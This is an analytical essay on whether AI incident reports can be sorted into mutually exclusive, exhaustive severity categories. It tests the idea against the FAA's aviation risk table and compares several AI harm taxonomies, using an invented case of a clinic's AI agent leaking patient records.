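# Can every AI incident be given exactly one severity category?

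## The aviation requirement and the AI reports it would be applied to

A severity category is a label, such as "minor" or "catastrophic", for how bad a harm is. Safety engineers sort harms into a handful of these categories to decide which problems to deal with first when time and money are limited. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, adopted categories written so that each effect of a hazard would fall into exactly one. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since written laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and a regulator might reasonably want to sort those reports the same way. But a single AI incident can invade thousands of people's privacy, cost somebody money and put somebody else in hospital, and it is not obvious which category its report should get.

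### How a hazard analysis works

The FAA's rule is part of hazard analysis, a way of studying possible accidents before they happen. The analyst starts with a hazard, such as ice on a runway. A hazard is a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. The analyst then lists the hazard's effects, which are the specific harmful results it could have. An airliner might slide on the ice and scrape a wingtip, or it might slide into another aircraft and kill dozens of people.

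Each effect gets two ratings, severity and likelihood. Severity is how bad the loss or harm would be. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (Order 8040.4C, 2023) divides it into five levels, from minimal to catastrophic. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard produces an effect of that severity. The FAA normally measures it per hour of flight, in seven bands, from "frequent" at one in 100,000 or more to "extremely improbable" below one in ten billion. If, hypothetically, the scraped wingtip had a likelihood of one in a million per flight hour and the collision one in a billion, there would be an average of ten scraped wingtips a year and one collision a century at ten million flight hours a year, the traffic the FAA assumes in its conversion table.

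These ratings help determine what has to be done about a hazard. The analyst plots each effect on a risk matrix, a chart with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, divided into green, yellow and red regions. If any effect lands in the red, the whole hazard counts as high risk. Somebody then has to reduce the risk, and only the top managers of the offices concerned can accept it. A hazard with a point in the yellow and none in the red can stay as it is, provided the office tracks it. A hazard with every point in the green needs only a written record.

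The icy runway gets a single risk level, which comes from its worst plotted point, but it doesn't get a single severity because analysts rate the severity of each effect separately. The FAA reminds them in its order that the effects of one hazard differ in both severity and probability.

### One category and only one

Categories are mutually exclusive when no case falls into more than one of them, and collectively exhaustive when every case in scope falls into at least one. Sorting a class by month of birth meets both conditions, since every child has exactly one birth month. Sorting the same class by sport meets neither, because some children play more than one sport and some play none.

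The teacher can easily fix the second scheme by putting each child under their main sport and adding a box marked "none" for the rest. Every child then has exactly one label, but the list no longer shows that half the footballers can swim, and a child who likes both sports equally may give a different answer next week. Any set of severity categories can be fixed the same way, with a tie-breaking rule for cases that fit more than one category and a leftover category for cases that fit none. So it is fairly easy to show that every AI incident can literally be given exactly one category. It is harder to find out whether that category would be informative, whether it would mean the same thing from one report to the next, and whether two people looking at the same facts would pick it.

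The FAA states its version of the requirement in Appendix C, paragraph 4 of the order. The agency calls its categories mutually exclusive because "any discrete effect must only fall within one of the categories", and collectively exhaustive because every potential effect must fit in one of them. This was a deliberate aim, since the FAA lists the new exclusive and exhaustive severity definitions among its changes from the 2017 version, followed by likelihood definitions with the same two properties.

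Many readers will know the rule from a looser paraphrase, which applies it to "every occurrence". An occurrence is an accident or incident that has happened, and it can have several effects. Suppose an airliner slides off a runway, breaks one passenger's leg and crushes a drone. Under the paraphrase, that occurrence gets one severity category. The FAA's wording assigns a category to each discrete effect, so the occurrence could get one category or two, depending on whether the broken leg and the crushed drone are separate effects.

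The order does not settle that. It defines "effect" but not "discrete", and its severity table describes an effect that "includes" injuries or damage, which suggests that a single effect could be the whole outcome of a crash. The paraphrase is therefore a defensible reading, at least for aviation. Another passage counts against this reading. When two aircraft nearly collide, the FAA lets analysts use the event as a basis for predicting effects in all five severity categories, and they don't have to choose one category for the near miss itself. The difference between "effect" and "occurrence" may seldom matter much for aircraft accidents, but it will matter a good deal for AI incidents because their effects can be of such different kinds.

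### Who had to follow the requirement

The FAA's acting administrator, Polly Trottenberg, signed the order on 29 September 2023. It took effect 18 months later, at the end of March 2025, so that offices had time to rewrite their guidance and train their staff. The FAA's public register of orders shows that the agency cancelled it on 15 September 2026. Three days later, the register still listed no successor, although it lists one for each of the three earlier versions in the series.

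The register gives no reason for the cancellation, but a reorganisation may have contributed. In January 2026 the FAA announced a new safety office that would run a single safety management system and risk strategy for the whole agency, according to AIN's *FAA Reorg Creates SMS, AAM Units, Streamlines Activities* (2026). The aviation news site AVweb reported that the office would combine safety processes that five separate units had run. This would reduce the need for an order about coordinating several systems, but the link to the cancellation is a guess. The order remains an unusually explicit official statement of what "one category and only one" would mean, and it can serve as a test for AI reports whether or not it binds anyone in aviation.

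Even while it was in force, the aviation requirement applied more narrowly than its wording might suggest. It covered six parts of the FAA, including the Air Traffic Organization and the offices for airports and commercial space flight, but not airlines or aircraft makers. Its specific provisions applied only when a safety issue or planned change affected more than one of the six, and even then the offices involved could agree to use another method. The companion handbook, the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024), also concerns assessments that involve more than one office.

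An office working alone on a problem could keep its own definitions. The Air Traffic Organization, for example, has its own manual, the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026). Some offices had no definitions for the categories below "hazardous", the lowest level that includes deaths, and the FAA did not expect them to write any. In those offices a broken leg had no severity category, so their scheme was not exhaustive. The FAA seems to have wanted the strict definitions mainly as a common language for offices that otherwise rate risk differently, rather than as a way to classify everything that goes wrong in the air.

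The order also defines severity as "a prediction of how bad the effect of a hazard can be". Its definition of "effect" includes outcomes that have already occurred, so its definitions don't rule out rating a past event, and the FAA discovers some hazards through accidents. But the order is not a form for reporting accidents, which aircraft operators report to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board.

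This difference in direction makes the requirement harder to meet when reporting an incident. An analyst predicting what runway ice might do can divide the possibilities into as many effects as seem useful and rate each one separately. Someone reporting a past event has to take the harms in whatever combination they occurred, and the form may have only one box for severity.

### AI incident reports

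For years most records of AI failures came from journalists. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection that at the time held over 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. Aviation was one of the database's two models. Deaths per passenger mile in air travel had fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributed partly to the industry's practice of recording and studying its accidents.

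McGregor also recognised that the comparison is limited, because aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI almost anywhere. In one entry in the database, a social media platform's software translated a user's "good morning" post as "attack them", and police arrested the user. That harm would fall outside a scale based on injuries and damaged aircraft. The database's designers let outside groups build their own taxonomies side by side instead of imposing one classification, partly because the companies and civil society organisations behind the project found it hard to agree on common norms.

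A library of press reports can use several competing classifications, but the reports considered here go to a public authority that has to decide how to handle them. The organisation that built the AI system (the developer) or the one that put it to use (the deployer) files them, in some cases because the law requires it, as with "serious incidents" under the EU's AI Act and "critical safety incidents" under California's SB 53. The authority has several reasons to want a severity category on each report.

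The most immediate purpose is triage. An official with two hundred new reports needs to know which ones to read first. A rough ranking is enough for this, and a few mistakes in the middle of it do little harm.

Clear boundaries between severity categories matter more when the category determines the reporting deadline. If a company has less time to report a more severe event, it has to judge the severity on its own before it files, probably with incomplete information. A vague boundary then becomes a legal problem, because a company that picks the lower category may have missed its deadline.

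Tracking trends is the most demanding use of severity categories. McGregor noted how difficult it was for researchers to show whether, say, AI incidents involving policing were becoming more common. A severity category would let a regulator also ask whether incidents are getting worse. But counts of "major" incidents can be compared from one year to the next only if "major" means the same in both years, and the same for a chatbot as for a delivery robot. A category that works well enough for triage could be useless for tracking trends.

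### The clinic case

An invented example shows the difficulty. A clinic uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to handle its patient records. The agent leaks 40,000 records, and thieves use some of them to commit $300,000 of insurance fraud, altering one patient's record in the process. The clinic later relies on the altered record, gives the patient the wrong dose of a drug, and seriously injures them.

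Each harm in this story is easy to describe on its own. The leak violates the privacy of 40,000 people, most of whom may never notice any consequence. The fraud causes a financial loss that can be stated in dollars. The overdose or underdose physically injures one person. The harms differ in kind, in how many people they affect and in how directly the AI agent caused them. The agent leaked the records itself, while the injury also required thieves and a dosing decision that relied on a false record.

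The harms may also come to light at different times. On the day of the leak, the clinic that deployed the agent knows only about the records. The insurer might find the fraud weeks later, and it could take even longer for anyone to connect a patient's injury with a stolen file. The agent's developer may learn of all this late or only in part. A report filed in the first week and one filed after six months would describe very different events, though both would be accurate when written.

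If the FAA's wording applied here and the leak, the fraud and the injury counted as three discrete effects, the clinic could meet the requirement by giving each its own severity. But the regulator's form has one box for the whole incident. Which category should the clinic enter, and what would the regulator learn from it?

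## Does the aviation table itself meet the requirement?

Testing the FAA's categories on aircraft accidents, which they were written for, will make the clinic's question easier to answer. If a plane crash doesn't fit exactly one category, some of the clinic's difficulty comes from the requirement rather than from AI.

The FAA defines the five categories in Table C-1 of its order. Above the lowest category, an effect qualifies if it "includes any of" the conditions listed for that category. The conditions are these:

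| Category | Deaths | Injuries | Damage to an aircraft with people aboard | Damage to a drone of 55 pounds or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal ("negligible safety effect") | – | – | – | – |
| Minor | – | 1–2 minor | Minor | Substantial |
| Major | – | 1–2 serious, or 3 or more minor | Substantial | Hull loss |
| Hazardous | 1–2, without hull loss of an aircraft with people aboard | 3 or more serious | Hull loss without deaths | – |
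| Catastrophic | 3 or more | – | Hull loss with at least 1 death | – |

Hull loss means, roughly, that the aircraft is beyond repair or not worth repairing. The agency refers analysts to the federal accident-reporting rules for the meaning of "serious injury" and "substantial damage." Under those rules a broken leg normally counts as serious, so the passenger's broken leg in the earlier runway example is a Major effect. If the crushed drone weighs 55 pounds or more, its loss is also Major, and the accident gets the same category whether the analyst treats it as one effect or two.

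### Why the categories must not overlap

An analyst estimates a separate likelihood for each severity category. When a point on the risk matrix lies close to the line between two colours, the FAA recommends that the analyst consider adding the probabilities of all more severe effects to the probability of the effect in question. The sum should be the probability of an outcome at least that bad.

Suppose a hazard causes four catastrophic accidents and four hazardous ones over 10 million flight hours. The estimated chance of an outcome that is hazardous or worse is then 4 + 4 = 8 in 10 million per flight hour. If each catastrophic accident also met a condition for Hazardous and the analyst recorded it under both categories, the Hazardous count would rise to eight and the estimate to 12 in 10 million, although there were still only eight accidents. This error would move the result from the FAA's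 "extremely infrequent" band, which ends at one in a million, into "infrequent".

The general rule for two events A and B is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Simple addition gives the right answer only if the last term is zero. Mutually exclusive categories guarantee that it is.

Another way to avoid double counting is to make each category include all the more severe ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which proposes a framework for weather warnings, gives an example. A storm is "moderate or worse" if it has hailstones of at least 20 millimetres or gusts of at least 25 metres per second, and severe if it has hailstones of at least 50 millimetres or gusts of at least 35 metres per second. Every severe storm is therefore also in the "moderate or worse" category. Because the probability of "moderate or worse" already includes the probability of severe, a forecaster has no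 reason to add the two, and can subtract the second from the first to find the chance of a storm that is moderate and no worse.

Overlap does no harm in that scheme because everyone knows exactly how much there is. In the aviation table, only some catastrophic crashes also meet a condition for Hazardous, so an analyst can't correct for the overlap without checking the individual cases.

### A crash that fits two categories

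No combination of deaths and aircraft losses can meet the conditions of two categories in the FAA's table, evidently by design. One or two deaths are Hazardous only if no aircraft with people aboard is lost. Losing such an aircraft is Hazardous only if nobody dies. If both happen, the effect is Catastrophic.

But the conditions for injuries have no such qualification. A crash that destroys a small aircraft, kills one person and seriously injures four others is both Catastrophic, because of the hull loss with a death, and Hazardous, because of the four serious injuries. If a fifth survivor escapes with bruises, the crash also meets a condition for Minor.

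The table as written is not mutually exclusive. Leaving drones aside, 89 of 108 possible outcomes meet conditions in at least two categories. The 108 outcomes come from sorting the numbers of deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries each into none, one or two, and three or more, and damage to the aircraft into none, minor, substantial and hull loss (3 × 3 × 3 × 4). These outcomes aren't equally likely, so the share of real accidents that overlap may differ, but an accident that kills someone will often injure someone else.

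### Two ways to repair the overlap

One fix is to classify each effect separately. The hull loss with a death would be Catastrophic, and the four serious injuries would be Hazardous. This satisfies the wording of the requirement, which applies to each discrete effect. But it brings back the double counting, because the crash now adds to the likelihood of both categories in the sum.

It is also hard to know where to stop dividing. If the death and the hull loss are separate effects too, each is only Hazardous, because each is rated without the other. The crash would then have no catastrophic effect. If the analyst also treats each injured person as a separate effect, the four serious injuries drop from Hazardous to Major. The thresholds make sense only if the analyst keeps the harms from one outcome together. The FAA (2024) gives a related warning in its handbook, telling teams not to divide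 hazards unnecessarily because they could end up with several lower-risk hazards instead of a few higher-risk ones.

The other repair is the highest-category rule, which places a case that meets the conditions of several categories in the most severe one. Under this rule, the analyst counts the crash once, as Catastrophic, and the probabilities add up correctly. Almost all analysts probably do this in practice.

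However, the FAA doesn't state this rule in the order. The closest instruction is that a hazard takes the colour of its worst plotted point. That instruction applies after each effect has a severity and a likelihood, so it can't determine which severity a single effect should have.

The severity instructions in the FAA's manual for air traffic services also include no rule for an effect that meets the criteria of two categories. The FAA tells safety panels to rate the severity of each effect separately and then find the hazard's highest risk. That risk may not belong to the most severe effect, because a milder effect may happen much more often.

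The aviation table does not seem to give every accident exactly one category. Under the manual's criteria, an accident is Catastrophic if somebody dies, and Hazardous if there is neither a death nor substantial damage to the airframe. A collision on the ground that badly damages an aircraft but kills nobody seems to fit neither description. The manual's table of examples puts the same collision in both categories, as Catastrophic in the list of effects for air traffic control and Hazardous in the list for flight crews. The FAA requires the final rating to agree with the criteria, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because the criteria don't seem to cover this collision.

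*Guidance Material*, a European document on air traffic safety, includes a highest-category rule. Analysts rate a hazard on several indicators, such as how long it lasts and how many aircraft it affects. If the indicators point to different severity classes, the analyst may take the highest "as a first assumption". The document warns that this could be too cautious if the lower-rated indicators matter more.

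For example, a fault could affect every aircraft in the area, but too briefly to affect safety. The number of aircraft would put it in class 1, the most severe, and the duration would put it in class 5, the least severe. Under the highest-category rule, it would go in class 1, along with accidents. *Guidance Material* therefore recommends that analysts record all the conflicting classifications for later use, not just the highest.

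### Effects that no category covers

Whether the table is collectively exhaustive depends on what "negligible safety effect" means in the Minimal category. If it is meant literally, a serious effect missing from the other four lists has no category. If Minimal is a residual category for everything those lists omit, the table is exhaustive by definition, but some effects in Minimal may be serious.

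Damage to property on the ground is the clearest example. Suppose a 50-pound drone crashes into an empty warehouse and burns it down. Nobody is hurt, the drone is under the 55-pound limit, and none of the conditions mentions buildings. In the same order, the FAA defines safety as a state in which the risk of injury "or property damage" is acceptable. By that definition, losing a warehouse is more than a negligible safety effect, but Minimal is the only category left for it.

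The exclusion of commercial space flight is less of a problem. A footnote to the table excludes space vehicles, their crews and their other participants. A scheme has to cover only the cases within its scope, so an explicit exclusion doesn't make it incomplete. But the exclusion did make the common table of limited use to the FAA's own office for commercial space flight.

The table's wording also leaves a gap, because the four categories above Minimal apply to an "expected unintentional effect". Read strictly, that phrase excludes sabotage, so a bomb that killed a hundred passengers would have no suitable category. The handbook version of the table has "unexpected" where the order has "expected". One of the two is probably a slip, and analysts presumably ignore it, but read strictly, the two versions cover different effects.

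The clinic case falls mostly into these gaps. The leak of 40,000 records injures nobody directly and damages no aircraft, so it is Minimal if that category covers everything left over, and otherwise it has no category. The same is true of the $300,000 fraud. The patient's serious injury is Major, so the highest-category rule makes the whole incident Major. A regulator who saw only that label could not distinguish this incident from one in which the clinic kept its records secure and gave one patient the wrong dose. If the patient had not been injured, the incident would have been Minimal even if the clinic had leaked 40 million records.

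The FAA wrote the table for aviation, so it could reasonably concentrate on injured people and damaged aircraft. An AI regulator could add conditions for privacy and money. Each new condition would close a gap but also create overlaps, because leaks, thefts and injuries can occur in any combination.

### Any list of conditions can pass

A regulator can always remove those overlaps with a tie-breaking rule and those gaps with a residual category, as the teacher did with the sports. For severity, the natural tie-breaking rule is to list the categories from most to least severe and put each case in the first one whose conditions it meets.

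Let C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ be the conditions for the categories, from most to least severe. Category k contains the cases that meet Cₖ and none of C₁, …, Cₖ₋₁. The residual category contains the cases that meet none of the n conditions. Every case falls into exactly one category, and mathematicians call such a division a partition.

The argument holds for any fixed order of categories, whether or not it reflects severity, as long as each condition has a yes-or-no answer. An analyst could reverse the order, putting the mildest category first, and still have a partition. The crash with one death, four serious injuries and one bruised survivor would then be Minor because of the bruises. A scheme with a single category for every incident would also meet the requirement.

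The highest-category rule is much more sensible than these alternatives, but it also discards information. An accident that wrecks a light aircraft and kills its pilot, the only person aboard, counts as Catastrophic, and so does an airliner accident that kills 300 passengers. The rule also tends to put cases in the upper categories, because one severe harm is enough. Of the 108 outcomes counted earlier, it places 45 in Catastrophic, 45 in Hazardous, 14 in Major, three in Minor and one in Minimal. AI incidents would have more ways to reach the top category, because the list would include more kinds of harm.

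### An aviation dataset with one label per record

Recorded aviation data show that a category can be formally correct and still mean little. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges records from 128 sources into a collection of 279,485 aviation occurrences. Most of the sources are national authorities, and the US National Transportation Safety Board supplied about 61% of the source records. The sources classify events differently, so Kolomiiets needed a common set of labels.

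The rule for the type of occurrence accepts only the labels "accident", "incident" and "combat loss". It changes anything else to "accident", including a blank field and the label "serious incident". Every record therefore has exactly one type, and 99.17% are classed as accidents. Kolomiiets warns that this figure results from the rule and does not measure how common accidents are in aviation.

These three labels carry an average of about 0.07 bits of information per record, as measured by Shannon entropy, a standard measure, whereas three equally common labels would carry about 1.58. International aviation rules formally define serious incidents, and several of the sources use the term, but a search of the corpus for that type of occurrence finds none.

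The severity field combines a precedence rule with a residual category. An occurrence is "fatal" if anyone died. With no known deaths, it is "hull loss" if any source reports one. Three lower levels follow, and everything left over is "unknown". Of all occurrences, 20.92% are classified as fatal, 3.49% as hull loss, 0.33% in the three lower levels combined and 75.26% as unknown.

The precedence rule loses little information here. A crash that destroys an aircraft and kills its passengers appears only as "fatal" in the severity field, but a separate field records the hull loss. The residual category, "unknown", is a bigger problem because it mixes events the sources barely describe with events in which they record that nobody died. The corpus's totals imply that more than 75,000 of the "unknown" records have a death count of zero.

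The three lower levels aren't comparable between countries either. Kolomiiets took the injury and damage data for these levels only from the Australian investigation authority. Counting the records by source would therefore make it look as if Australian investigators handled nearly all of the world's minor aviation accidents.

Giving each record one label also erased evidence of disagreement. Two authorities sometimes classify the same event differently, for example as an accident in one country and a serious incident in another. The corpus keeps one class and drops the other. Its 10,757 occurrences with more than one source would have been useful for checking how often authorities agree, but Kolomiiets notes that the disagreement rate can't be recovered from the published data. Recording every conflicting classification, as the European advice recommends, would have preserved that information.

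Giving each record one label also doesn't guarantee correct totals. The corpus has a separate record for each aircraft, so a mid-air collision produces two records. When the authorities entered the combined death toll on both, a researcher who adds up the deaths will count them twice.

None of this shows how well the FAA's definitions worked in use, since Kolomiiets merged old databases rather than applying Table C-1. The most dependable severity label in the corpus is probably "fatal", which is based almost entirely on a simple count of deaths, but that count is available for only 52.5% of the records.

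## Kind of harm and degree of harm

The FAA's table deals with deaths, injuries and damaged aircraft. AI incidents can involve many other kinds of harm, often several at once, and this suggests a quick argument that nobody could sort them into exclusive categories:

1. One AI incident can involve several harm types, such as invasion of privacy, financial loss and physical injury.
2. The requirement, applied to incident reports, allows each incident only one category.
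3. The categories are harm types.
4. Therefore some incidents belong in more than one category, and the classification fails.

The clinic case shows that one incident can involve several harm types, and the rules allow only one category per incident. If the categories were harm types, some incidents could not be given exactly one category unless the regulator added a tie-breaking rule such as "choose the main harm".

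Severity categories such as "minor" and "catastrophic" describe the degree of harm, while harm types such as "privacy" and "financial loss" describe the kind. An incident can involve several kinds of harm and still have exactly one level of severity.

Suppose there are m harm types, and let s₁(x), …, sₘ(x) be the severity levels of incident x for each type. This list is the incident's harm profile. The argument shows that several entries in the profile can be above the lowest level. The requirement is only that each incident have a single value S(x), and the highest-category rule meets it by setting S(x) = max(s₁(x), …, sₘ(x)).

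The parcel has one weight because the scales measure books and kettles in the same unit. Harm has no obvious common unit. Suppose a regulator rates privacy harm and physical harm as low, medium or high, and an incident is high for privacy and medium for injury. The highest-category rule rates the incident "high", but this is informative only if a "high" loss of privacy is worse than a "medium" injury. Using the same words on both scales doesn't make it so. The objection therefore fails as stated, but an incident with several harm types can have one meaningful severity level only if the levels are comparable across types.

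### What happened and how bad it was

Aviation authorities already treat kind and degree as separate questions. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) is a shared list of 36 kinds of event, including bird strikes, fires and loss of control in flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, developed it with a group of American government officials and industry leaders.

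One occurrence can have several of these categories. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, investigators code the occurrence under both. ICAO permits this because the purpose is to prevent accidents, and anyone studying engine failures would miss this one if investigators recorded only the loss of control. The usage notes give many other combinations. For example, when two aircraft come too close and at least one is on the ground, four categories may apply, alone or together: air traffic management, ground collision, navigation error and runway incursion.

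The notes also rule out some combinations. A drone that strays from its path after losing its data link normally counts as a loss of control. But if the link failed because a component broke, investigators use only the category for component failures. ICAO seems to allow a second category when it adds information and exclude it when it would mislead.

In the same document, ICAO explains that accidents and incidents generally differ only in the degree of injury or damage. An engine failure followed by a loss of control could be either, depending on how much injury or damage it caused. The occurrence would have two categories for what happened but only one for severity.

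The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* makes the same separation. "Hard landing" and "fuel starvation" are occurrence categories, while "accident", "serious incident" and "incident" form a separate classification. This second classification depends on more than harm, since an event in which nobody was hurt can be a serious incident if an accident was highly probable.

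Even when a scale separates degree from kind, its degrees can overlap. Until the end of 2022, the ATSB defined an incident as an occurrence "other than an accident". Its definition since then omits those words and covers any event that affects, or could affect, the safety of an aircraft's operation. Under a literal reading, every accident is now also an incident, so the ATSB's list, like the FAA's table, needs a rule that assigns each event to the highest category it fits.

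### How AI schemes record harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early attempt to separate the kinds of AI harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which draws on CSET's experience of annotating about 100 incidents, divides harm into tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, and intangible harm, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. Each harm belongs to exactly one of these two categories.

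A single incident can involve both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Many families fell into debt, which was a tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families, which was an intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase therefore limit each harm, rather than each incident, to only one category, much as the FAA does with each "discrete effect".

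The finer categories in CSET's framework can overlap even for a single harm. Discrimination sometimes violates civil rights, and the framework has a category for each. CSET had a good reason to keep discrimination separate, because it wanted to study it, but an annotator could defend either label for the same harm.

The categories also barely distinguish degrees of harm. In CSET's version for the AI Incident Database, physical harm includes both scraped skin and death. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work. Annotators who apply CSET's taxonomy in the database do fill in a "tangible harm level", but this seems to record whether harm happened, nearly happened or could happen, so a scraped knee and a fatal crash would have the same level.

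Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since added severity ratings. Their *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate how bad each type of harm was. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident had three ratings for each of ten harm types, one per "pathway": direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred from the description. This makes 30 ratings per incident, or 44,940 altogether.

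Each incident also had a single risk domain, such as "malicious actors" (567 incidents) or "privacy and security" (112), and the counts for the seven domains add up to 1,498. This reverses the aviation scheme, in which an occurrence can have several labels for what happened but only one for how bad it was. The designers of a scheme evidently choose which question gets a single answer, and the nature of AI incidents doesn't determine that choice.

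The MIT scales run from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. Every incident can therefore be given a level on every scale. A database leak, for example, can be rated for environmental harm even if no report mentions the environment. But the lowest level then combines slight harm, no harm and harm that the reports left out.

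This can mislead people who use the data later. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly the ratings for each harm type were spread over five levels. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.4612 on one of their indices, but their formula would give 0.4619 if every incident had the same rating on all three pathways. Environmental harm seems to top the list because almost every incident has the same low rating for it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't imply greater severity, though they also suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look in setting priorities. A regulator who followed the ranking would start with a kind of harm the tracker rarely records.

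MIT now rates 13 types of harm, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. An incident whose only serious effect was psychological might have been rated negligible on all ten older scales but serious on the new psychological one. Under the highest-category rule, its severity would have risen although the incident hadn't changed. So even a severity level that doesn't mention any kind of harm depends on which kinds the scheme includes.

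Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose a schema closer to the regulator's form. It has one field for the severity of the incident and eight separate fields for harm: physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal and human rights. In principle, separating severity from kind of harm answers the overlap objection.

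The taxonomy has a separate severity field, but its definitions of the four severity levels still mix kind of harm with degree. The examples for "critical" are nationwide outages and complete system failures, those for "moderate" are regional outages and partial loss of service, and those for "low" are minor interruptions and brief slowdowns. These make sense for telecommunications and power networks, the sectors for which Agarwal and Nene wrote the taxonomy, but they cover only disruption of a service. The clinic's leak interrupted nothing, so the examples don't help in judging its severity. A slowdown of a few seconds that killed somebody would seem to be "low", even though the field for physical harm would record a death.

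A fourth approach is to have no severity field, as in the reporting template from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The template lists eight harm types, including "other", with the instruction "select all that apply". The reporter describes the impact in words and can add the number of people affected and the economic damage, marking each figure as known, estimated or unknown.

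This spares the reporter a judgement that may be premature in the first week and lets officials apply the same standard to every report. But officials can do so only if the reports contain the facts they need, and the fields for numbers and economic damage appear to be optional. The template would record the clinic's three harm types, but an official with two hundred new reports couldn't tell from it whether to read the clinic's first.

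### How many incidents involve several harm types?

If only one AI incident in a thousand involved more than one type of harm, a regulator could reasonably ignore the problem. Nobody seems to have published the share, although researchers have collected data that could be used to estimate it.

The closest study is by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They examined 499 publicly reported incidents and assigned each one up to two harms from a list of 41, keeping the two most severe if there were more. Because of this cap, their data can't show the average number of harms per incident, but the cap wouldn't affect a count of incidents with more than one. They report how often each harm occurred but not how many incidents had two.

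They do count causes, or "failure modes", with no limit on how many an incident can have. The counts add up to 557, so if every incident had at least one cause, at most 58 of the 499 (12%) had more than one. That doesn't settle the question about harms, since one cause can do several kinds of damage. For example, a fraudster who imitates an executive's voice to obtain a payment steals both the executive's identity and the company's money.

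Even a published share of incidents with more than one type of harm would need careful reading. Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome when a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, so some of the harms they recorded may never have happened. The share would also depend on how finely the list divides harm. Their 41 types of harm belong to 12 broader categories, so an incident with two harms from the same category would count as having two types under the 41-type list but one under the 12 categories.

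The threshold for counting a harm also matters. In the MIT data, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm, so at most 22% were rated higher. A leak that also causes a small financial loss could count as having one harm type or two, depending on the threshold.

For designing a form, it's probably enough that the people who classify such incidents are familiar with them. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which uses data from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, notes that the harm types in AIAAIC's taxonomy are not mutually exclusive.

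### Can exclusive categories be informative?

Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive "without becoming too coarse to be informative". This question covers taxonomies in general, including those for kinds of harm.

In one sense the answer is yes, because each combination of ticks in the template's eight boxes can be treated as its own category. For example, "privacy and financial harm, but nothing else" would be one category, and "privacy, financial and physical harm" another. There are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations with at least one tick, and every completed form falls into exactly one of them, with no loss of information about the boxes.

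Such lists quickly become too long to use. Ten harm types with five severity levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible profiles. The 1,498 incidents in the MIT data could fill only a tiny fraction of these, and a regulator could not look for a trend in a category that contains one incident. A list of exclusive categories can therefore be detailed only if it is long.

Broad risk categories seem adequate for comparing companies' risk disclosures with AI incidents in bulk, but they would be a poor guide to what happened to any particular victim. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed, matching the two by risk type. Two people checked whether the matched passages described the harm that had occurred. The matching held up well, but both checkers found a mismatch in four cases, all involving risk types, such as "lack of robustness", that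 cover very different harms.

Residual categories such as "other" become less precise as the world changes. ICAO had no category for bird strikes until 2008, so investigators filed them under "other". When ICAO added one, it suggested that users relabel their old records. Otherwise, a graph of bird strikes would show none before 2008. AI changes quickly, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now classify most incidents as "other".

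The information scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star doubted that any classification in practical use could be exclusive and complete. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), they argued that no working system they had examined met both ideals while also using one sorting principle consistently. Their doubt is compatible with the earlier proof that any list of yes-or-no conditions can produce a partition, because the proof assumes that each condition has a definite answer. In practice, people have to decide whether a loss was "serious" or a harm "psychological", and they make exceptions when the rules give silly results.

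A natural reply is to ask several narrower questions, each with its own answer. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does this for 1,331 incidents involving children. It assigns each incident one primary failure mode, one category of direct harm to individuals and one category of wider harm to society. The failure mode counts add up to 1,331, so no incident is counted twice.

However, some of these questions have a single answer only because of a tie-breaking rule. The primary failure mode is the one that contributed "most proximally", and the others are not recorded. Similarly, a child might suffer both emotional distress and identity theft, but the form has room for only one type of direct harm. The question "Which harm did the child suffer?" may have several true answers, while "Did the child suffer identity theft?" has only one, though the evidence may not reveal it. Narrower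 questions work better because each covers less, but it takes more of them to describe the same incident.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) take this approach further in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They begin with a precise question, such as in how many conversations per year an American user seeks help with suicidal thoughts and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. They then estimate trends in exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) and in harm per unit of exposure.

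Each of the two trends can be rising, flat or falling, which gives nine combinations. Four categories (escalating, mitigating, concentrating and receding) cover eight of these without overlap. If both trends are flat, or the data are too poor to tell, the result is "unclassifiable". This is less misleading than MIT's "negligible", which presents missing evidence as an absence of harm. But the framework classifies trends, not individual incidents, so the clinic can't use it to decide what to enter on its form.

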